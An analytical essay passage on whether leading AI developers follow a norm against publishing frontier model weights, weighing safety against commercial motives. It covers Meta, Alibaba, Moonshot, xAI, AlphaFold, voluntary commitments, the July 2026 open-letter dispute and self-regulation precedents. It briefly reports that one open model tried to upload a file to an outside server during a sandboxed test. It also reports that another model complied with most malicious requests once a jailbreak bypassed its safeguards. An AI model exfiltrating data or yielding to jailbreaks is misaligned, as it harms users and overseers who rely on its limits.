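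Muse Spark Open is the most revealing of these releases because it belongs to the same family as the model Meta had rated high-risk without safeguards six months earlier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training and met the thresholds in the company's safety framework, but doesn't describe a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Meta also advertised that the model would run on two desktop Macs, which weakens the protection that a large model's hardware requirements usually provide.

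The competition had changed by October. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed Muse Spark Open well ahead of any other American open model but behind two Chinese ones, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Publishing it would therefore give away less of Meta's commercial advantage than before, and would also add less to the danger. Meta's license protected some of the remaining advantage. According to Lambert, a company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can deploy the model, which lets Meta ask large cloud providers for a share of their income.

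Muse Wonder had come out days before. Lambert ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). "Security" could refer to misuse or to theft. "Performance" is harder to interpret, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model work worse.

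European law gave Meta another reason to treat the two models differently. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they are powerful enough to carry "systemic risk". Constantin (2026) observed in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that a frontier release would not qualify for the exemption. A developer therefore gains this legal advantage only by opening a more modest model than its best.

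The comparison holds the company, its chief executive and its main source of income constant. It doesn't isolate the effect of danger, because the models' abilities, Meta's plans to earn money from them and the strength of Chinese rivals all changed within 15 months. Meta ended up with the same policy as OpenAI and Google even though its advertising income doesn't depend on secrecy, which gives some support to the safety explanation. But the companies did not set their limits at the same level of danger. Meta published a model far stronger than gpt-oss, and each company seems to have set its limit somewhat below its own best model.

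### Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers

Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open models. Lambert counted more than 20 that were better than every Western open model except Meta's release and one by the American startup Reflection. But some of these companies have become more restrictive. *Open weights are quietly closing up*, an essay from mid-2026, observed that Alibaba was increasingly releasing models through its API first, and sometimes only there. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.6 required any business with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. DeepSeek, by contrast, made its terms more permissive.

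Alibaba sells cloud computing as well as goods, and free models should help it sell more computing. On August 3, 2026, it launched Qwen3.8-Max through its API and promised to release the weights the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Days later, it was planning to seek a share of revenue from the model's major users, according to The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026). On November 16, it launched Qwen4-Max but kept the weights closed. It promised to release smaller versions soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

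Alibaba does not appear to have explained why it withheld Qwen4-Max's weights, though it stressed safety at the launch. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba had kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws, removed data meant to improve attack skills, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A few weeks earlier, the Canadian AI company Cohere had said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that was not Alibaba's flagship, tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Alibaba could correct such a fault in a model it hosts, but that would be as much a reason to close the smaller versions as to close Qwen4-Max.

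Moonshot made the opposite choice with a model at least as capable. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that Moonshot had kept its promise. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Alibaba claimed that Qwen4-Max beat the Kimi model at coding, but Stan cites an analysis of Alibaba's own charts in which Kimi K3.1 led by 67.2 to 48.5 on one test of coding agents.

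Alibaba and Moonshot faced the same government and rivals in the same month, and both had trained their models to be less useful to attackers. If general ability is a fair guide to danger, the more dangerous model is the one that anyone can download. The simple commercial explanation doesn't fit either, because it predicts that Alibaba would publish its model to attract cloud customers and that Moonshot, which sells little besides its models, would not.

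A more careful commercial explanation fits both companies' choices. Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max through its own cloud and several of its own apps, so it may earn more as the only seller, as Google presumably does with Gemini. Moonshot is smaller, and publishing weights brings its model to the attention of customers who might otherwise never consider it. Moonshot was also the model's only seller for almost two weeks. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and someone could have explained the opposite choices equally well.

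Moonshot's treatment of hacking shows that a publisher can take danger seriously without withholding a model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the launch announcement frank about how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot did this partly by removing data about hacking. Moonshot evidently accepted that a model it couldn't monitor should be able to do less harm. An attacker with enough money and skill might still restore some of the ability Moonshot removed.

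After the Kimi release in early November, anyone could download a model that did slightly better on a general index than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. A month later, OpenAI and Google were still withholding the weights of both. The safety explanation easily justifies this, at least for Astra. OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking abilities critical, and Moonshot had trimmed those abilities in Kimi, so publishing Astra could still have added a great deal of danger. The commercial explanation is that the two companies were still selling these models and saw no reason to stop. A month is also very little time for a large company to reverse a policy.

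### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI sells access to Grok, so its business resembles OpenAI's more than Meta's. Musk has also warned about dangerous AI for longer than most of his competitors, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in developing the largest models. Commercial interest and a shared norm therefore both predict that xAI would withhold the weights of its flagship model, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave him an unusually strong reason to publish them.

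At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced versions of Grok. Musk answered, "No, but it will." In August 2025 he had said that xAI would open-source Grok 3 within six months, and that deadline had passed by then.

Musk said when Grok 3 would be published, and did not make publication conditional on a test of what people could do with it. A fixed delay could still serve safety, like the one-year lag that Hassabis suggested. But xAI's ban on using Grok 2 to train other large models protects the company from competitors rather than protecting the public from attackers. Even a developer with strong reasons to appear open has thus kept its current model closed and restricted the use of its old one. Among developers with roughly the same business model, a public commitment to openness made little difference to whether the flagship was released.

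### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind has released two generations of its protein model very differently. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists previously had to work out these shapes through slow and expensive experiments. DeepMind described the method in the journal *Nature* on July 15, 2021, and published the code under the Apache 2.0 license. It also released the weights, at first only for noncommercial use, and lifted that restriction in January 2022. By July 2022, a free public database held predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

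Secrecy would have given DeepMind only limited protection, because a university team led by the biochemist David Baker published a competing program, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as the AlphaFold 2 paper. DeepMind also had no drug business to protect until November 2021, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, launched Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs with AI and put Hassabis in charge of it as well.

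AlphaFold 3, which the two companies developed together, can also predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most drugs are small molecules, so this made the model much more valuable to drug companies. When the paper appeared in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, DeepMind published neither the code nor the weights. Scientists could use the model through a free website, but only for noncommercial research, with a daily limit on predictions and a short list of permitted small molecules. Isomorphic was already using the full model to design drugs and had signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that January.

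Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Few executives at the three companies have so plainly given a commercial reason for withholding a particular model. DeepMind had also considered misuse, consulting more than 50 outside experts, some of them on biosecurity, but Kohli's mention of Isomorphic suggests that danger was not the only reason.

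Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter to *Nature*, complaining that the journal had waived its policy on sharing code and that nobody could properly check or build on the results. Days later, Kohli promised to release the model for academic use within six months. DeepMind did so on November 11, 2024. Anyone could download the code for noncommercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights and accept terms that forbade commercial use and training similar models. By then several other developers, including Baidu and the startup Chai Discovery, had built their own versions from the published description.

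Asking academics to apply for the weights could improve safety, since DeepMind can reject applicants who look suspicious. The ban on commercial use is harder to explain on safety grounds, because a pharmaceutical company is no more likely than a university to make a biological weapon. It is, however, much more likely to compete with Isomorphic.

The comparison holds the developer, much of its leadership and the scientific field constant, but not the danger. A model that predicts how small molecules bind could in principle help someone design a toxin, and AI risk attracted far more attention in 2024 than in 2021. The researchers' protest also shows the signs of a norm that Finnemore and Sikkink look for, since disapproval was followed by a justification and a partial change of conduct. This norm favored sharing, and it came from scientists rather than from other AI companies.

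Google's reasons for withholding Gemini's weights may differ from its reasons for withholding those of AlphaFold, a specialized tool. But the people who decide about Gemini work for a company that has openly withheld a model's weights to protect a sister company's business. Even if their concern about misuse is sincere, it can't be assumed to be their only reason.

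## Whether the companies expect restraint of one another

Each of the three companies could withhold the weights of its best model regardless of what the other two do. On Bicchieri's account, they share a norm only if each expects the others to withhold theirs and believes the others would blame it for publishing its own. People who expect something of one another usually say so, in a written agreement or in complaints about those who don't comply.

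### What the companies have put in writing

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden administration, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any on the market at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

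One of the eight commitments is about weights. The companies promised to invest in security "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" and to treat those weights as "core intellectual property for their business". They also promised to limit access to staff who needed it and to watch for insider threats, to reduce "the risk of unsanctioned release".

The key word is "unsanctioned". A company breaks this promise if lax security lets a thief or an angry employee publish its weights, but not if its own managers decide to publish them. The wording is also commercial, since it groups weights with trade secrets. The testing commitments are closer to the safety explanation. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test major new models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and to publish reports on the results. These commitments apply whether the model is open or closed.

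Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, according to AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

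The Seoul commitment is the nearest thing to a collective rule against publishing dangerous weights. Some models stay below a risk threshold only because the developer monitors users and blocks harmful requests. Those protections are lost when someone downloads the weights, so a developer that took the commitment seriously could not publish such a model. But the text never mentions publishing weights as a separate kind of deployment. It mentions weights only in connection with security, where the companies promise "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Each company also sets its own thresholds, so one could publish a model that another would withhold without either breaking the commitment.

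A stricter reading is unlikely because the signatories include Meta, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of Falcon. All four publish weights and would probably not have signed a promise to stop. Meta joined both sets of commitments and later published Llama 4 without obviously breaching either. Neither text contains a penalty, and a company that changes its approach under the Seoul commitments only has to explain why in public.

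The companies' own frameworks seem to work in the same way. OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework to decide that it could publish gpt-oss. Google has continued to release Gemma models since Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model, but Amodei did not present this as a matter of principle in Anthropic's July 2026 post. He left it to testing to determine whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open-weight models safer.

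In writing, the companies expect one another to prevent theft and to test dangerous models. They have no written rule against publishing weights, but they could share an unwritten one, so the best evidence has to come from how they act when someone else publishes weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. When the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models, the three companies had to decide what to say about the possible restrictions.

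In an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, July 14, 2026), Demis Hassabis warned that within 18 months, open-source models outside any government's control could pose grave biological and nuclear threats. He stressed that the big laboratories' own future models would be dangerous too. He proposed a standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, though they might eventually need its approval before offering a model in the United States.

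On July 22 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* described the companies lobbying to make officials worry about Chinese open models and to have government reviews cover American competitors, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, as well as themselves. The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that both companies were privately seeking restrictions on Chinese open models.

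OpenAI's public statements were much friendlier to openness. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. On July 23 Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

The next day Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared the company's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its 25 initial signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Mistral but none of the three companies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not sign,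 and Amodei published his post on July 27 to explain its position.

| Company | Its own open-weight models | The July letter | What it wanted from government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss and a few narrow tools | Signed late | A national framework for evaluating new models |
| Google | Gemma | Signed late | Hassabis proposed a standards body to test all frontier models |
| Anthropic | None | Did not sign | Mandatory testing of capable models, tighter chip controls and action against distillation |

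The three agreed much more on testing than on openness. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

### What a signature committed a company to

In Microsoft's later copy (2026) of the letter, the signatories ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They don't promise to release any models themselves, and they describe a division of labor that suits closed developers, with organizations "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper models for everything else. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign the letter and keep their flagship models closed without contradicting themselves.

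The letter's signatories, who include leaders of OpenAI and Google, acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they also write that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe" and that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models makes the danger worse. Both companies sell such models, so if their leaders believe everything in the letter, they doubt part of the safety case for withholding their own weights.

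Companies often sign letters that they would have worded differently, and OpenAI had another reason to sign this one. Forlini suggests that, having just had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI feared officials would start deciding which models companies could offer. A developer can oppose that power without having a view on releasing weights. If the reports of OpenAI's private lobbying are right, its signature is also weak evidence of what it wanted.

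Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* argues that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights, because chip sellers gain from every extra model while closed developers sell exclusive access. This argument fits the first 25 names better than the final list, which includes two of the three leading sellers of closed models. Google also has cloud and chip businesses to consider, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, depends heavily on selling access.

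The three companies had no shared norm against publishing weights for the split to break, because OpenAI and Google had already published some before July. A narrower norm against publishing the most dangerous models could have survived the letter, since all three companies kept withholding their flagships. But the letter does show that OpenAI and Google didn't feel obliged to stand with Anthropic when other companies criticized it for not supporting open weights.

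### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic more than once of seeking safety rules that would protect its closed models from cheaper rivals. When the letter was published, he wrote that the entire tech industry "save for Anthropic" had come out in favor of open-source AI. That was an exaggeration, and it did not explain why OpenAI and Google had hesitated.

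Mike Masnick made a more careful case in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt. He accepted that Amodei did not want a ban, but thought Amodei wanted to restrict the conditions that make good open models possible. Masnick's best argument is about distillation. If every capable model has to pass a safety test, he reasoned, the test will catch a dangerous model however its developer trained it, so a crackdown on distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hold back cheaper competitors.

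Testing could address one of Amodei's two worries by catching a model that helps terrorists build a weapon. It would do little about the danger he ranked first, an authoritarian government that built a powerful model for its own army. If distillation lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier with fewer chips, as he claims, stopping it might slow such a government down. Stopping distillation would also protect Anthropic's revenue, so his support for it is poor evidence of either motive.

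Masnick also warned that compulsory testing could become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. If a full set of tests cost $10 million, an invented figure, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but more than twice what OpenAI spent on computing to train the larger gpt-oss model. Jack Clark of Anthropic had answered a similar complaint from Sacks by proposing simple rules with thresholds that protect startups, according to The Decoder. Amodei's post also favors exempting less capable models. Such an exemption would help a small company with a modest model, but not a small company trying to publish a model close to the frontier.

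Amodei's main reply is that the tests would apply to open and closed models alike, including Claude. This is a serious answer, because a company seeking only to slow its rivals would not ask to face the same delays. But the effect on open and closed models depends on what the testers measure. Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. If regulators test a model as its developer will offer it, a closed Muse Spark passes and an open one may fail, since users can remove the safeguards. If they test the model without safeguards, both fail, and closed developers lose their best products.

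A rule of the first sort would favor closed companies even if officials applied it impartially. That difference in treatment is justified if open release makes a model more dangerous, which is disputed. Otherwise, the rule protects incumbents for no good reason. In August, Amodei said that the rules he favored should allow for open-weight models but also deal with their particular dangers, according to Fortune (2026), which still leaves open which test to use.

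The Information's account of the lobbying can also be read in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed using an evaluation of a model's abilities to decide whether it needed a longer review, and they wanted competitors' models included. Some competitors replied that the government should concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable. A company would want its competitors tested if it sincerely thought testing was a duty, but also if it faced a delay of up to 30 days and didn't want a rival to use that time to catch up.

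### Who gets criticized, and for what

If withholding dangerous weights were a shared norm, the companies should object when others publish them, and for reasons beyond the copying of their own work. Anthropic has done so at least once. *2028*, its May 2026 paper on competition with China, criticizes Chinese laboratories for often releasing models with dangerous uses as open-weight. The reason given is that anyone can then remove the safeguards.

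The complaint is separate from the paper's passages on distillation, and Anthropic supported it with evidence about safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of the previous year. A US government center had found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic was accusing these developers of carelessness, as one would expect from a company that thinks developers have duties to the public.

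This evidence is weaker because the criticism is aimed at Chinese developers. The paper is about keeping democracies ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, and Chinese open models also compete with Claude on price. Criticism of Meta for publishing American models would be stronger evidence, but in July OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly asked that Meta submit to reviews, not that it stop publishing weights. The paper mentions that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. If Anthropic regarded this as more responsible conduct, it could have welcomed the change there. Instead, the paper presents it alongside low business adoption and investors' doubts about revenue, as a sign that Chinese open models are doing less well than people think.

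Hassabis warned of future danger from open-source models but did not accuse any developer of wrongdoing. At OpenAI, Dean Ball's remark about "full AI communism" was closer to criticism, but it was more about ownership than safety.

Punishment is harder to find than criticism. A closed developer could refuse to work with a company that publishes dangerous weights, or exclude it from joint safety research. The penalties discussed in July were the government's, and they were mostly for copying models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft, as quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*. Listing would in effect cut a company off from American technology unless it had a license. In June, Anthropic had given officials material for such a case by telling a Senate committee that Alibaba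 had carried out the largest distillation attack on it so far.

Anthropic supports penalties for developers that fail to test. It endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Axios reported that OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Even on testing, where the companies largely agree in principle, they disagree about how strict the law should be.

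The clearest social pressure that month fell on companies that had failed to defend open weights. Masnick writes that the absence of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the letter quickly became the main story, which led OpenAI and Google to reconsider. Anthropic held out, drew more criticism, and had to explain itself. Finnemore and Sikkink identify norms by disapproval and justification, which here point to a norm against opposing open models. Researchers' protest over AlphaFold 3 showed something similar. The norm is mild, since neither episode obliged a company to publish its flagship model, but it is the only norm in the July dispute that visibly changed what any of the three companies did.

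A different petition from the same week had support inside all three companies. Axios reported that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and that Anthropic joined them. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Many people were willing to say publicly that they would slow down if their rivals did. The petition was about the speed of development, so someone could support it whether they favored or opposed releasing weights.

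### How norms spread and how they fail

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that some conduct is right or wrong. If enough important actors accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Others then adopt the norm to conform, look legitimate or be well thought of, even without domestic pressure. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

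Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm among states at roughly a third of all countries, but they add that some countries count for more than others. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the support of states that make or use them. A norm against releasing weights depends even more on the developers able to build dangerous models, because a single developer can make such a model available to the whole world.

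Restraint by every developer is hard to achieve, even when each is likely to withhold a dangerous model. If, hypothetically, three developers could build such a model and each had a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all three would do so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, assuming they decide independently. With ten developers, it falls to about 35%. A shared norm would raise the odds by making each developer's restraint depend partly on the others', but for the same reason one breach could lead to several more.

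OpenAI acted as a norm entrepreneur in 2019, when it withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 and hoped that other developers would learn from its example. Several did hold back similar models for a while. This looks like the emergence of a norm, and perhaps the start of a cascade, but the developers whose participation mattered most in later years never joined. Meta published Llama, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot built their reputations on open models. Staff at a company such as Anthropic may have internalized the practice so fully that nobody proposes a release, but a norm within one firm would not show what that firm expects of others.

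A norm in decline should pass through roughly these stages in reverse. People would begin to debate a practice they had taken for granted. Companies that broke the rule would stop offering excuses, and their peers would stop asking for them. Eventually the companies that still complied would have to explain why. Amodei's post might seem to fit this last stage, since he was defending caution about open weights to an industry that had mostly come out in favor of them.

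But the norm can only have declined if it was once strong, and it is difficult to say when that was. Companies had to justify withholding their work in earlier years too. Sutskever already sounded defensive about secrecy in 2016, and some researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a stunt. The release of gpt-oss doesn't look like decline either, because OpenAI went to some trouble to show that the model was safe enough to publish. Stronger evidence of decline would be if OpenAI published a model it had rated High for biological risk without giving a reason, and neither Google nor Anthropic complained.

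Under Bicchieri's conditions, a social norm should weaken when people stop expecting others to follow it, which suggests another test. By the autumn of 2026 nobody could expect every leading developer to withhold its best model, because Moonshot had published Kimi K3 and then the stronger K3.1 Pro. The three companies still kept their flagships closed. They may care only about one another's conduct, or about that of American developers, in which case the norm could hold within that smaller group. Otherwise their restraint doesn't depend on what others do, and it comes from private conviction or self-interest rather than a social norm.

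### An industry code without penalties

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by the business researchers King and Lenox, examines Responsible Care, a program through which the American chemical industry tried to govern itself by mutual expectation. The industry's trade association started the program in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavorable share rose from 40% to 58%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so every firm suffered for the worst firm's conduct.

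The association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. All of them had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures firms needed but not how much pollution they had to cut. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so, and one board member said the approach relied on gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

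King and Lenox describe two predictions about such a program. Some scholars thought it could work by embarrassing executives in front of their peers, instilling new values and spreading good methods. Others expected firms to cheat. Polluters might join to improve their image, and members might adopt the codes on paper without doing the expensive work. The program could even become a "smoke screen" that made bad firms harder to tell from good ones.

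The results favored the pessimists. King and Lenox found no sign that membership had made firms cleaner, and members were improving more slowly than comparable firms outside the program. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Some members may still have been sincere, but the study shows that they couldn't make the others follow the code.

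The AI commitments have much the same design. Companies set their own thresholds, run many of their own tests and face no agreed penalty for breaking the commitments. They also have a similar reason to worry about one another, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws on all of them. Even a purely commercial developer therefore has some interest in a shared rule, provided its rivals bear a fair share of the burden.

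Outsiders can see whether an AI company has published its weights more easily than they could see whether a chemical plant had changed its procedures, so a company can't secretly break a rule against publishing them. But it can understate how dangerous a model is, and then publish it while claiming to have kept the rule. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open described no worst-case test, so outsiders had to take much of the company's judgment of the danger on trust.

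The nuclear power industry did better at checking its members. Its self-regulatory body inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Andrew King later concluded that effective programs rely on outside checks and on pressure from governments or campaigners, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The chemical industry later replaced its codes and introduced a security program with outside verification, its representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002).

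AI companies may not be free to impose the penalties themselves. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for ignoring a collective agreement. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly refused to deal with a developer because it gave away a competing model, a court might well conclude that they were dominant sellers protecting their prices. Their silence about Meta could therefore reflect legal advice as much as indifference, and any real penalty would probably have to come from the state. By August 2026 the United States had only a voluntary framework under which the government could review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had not disclosed its contents, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted edits to the draft.
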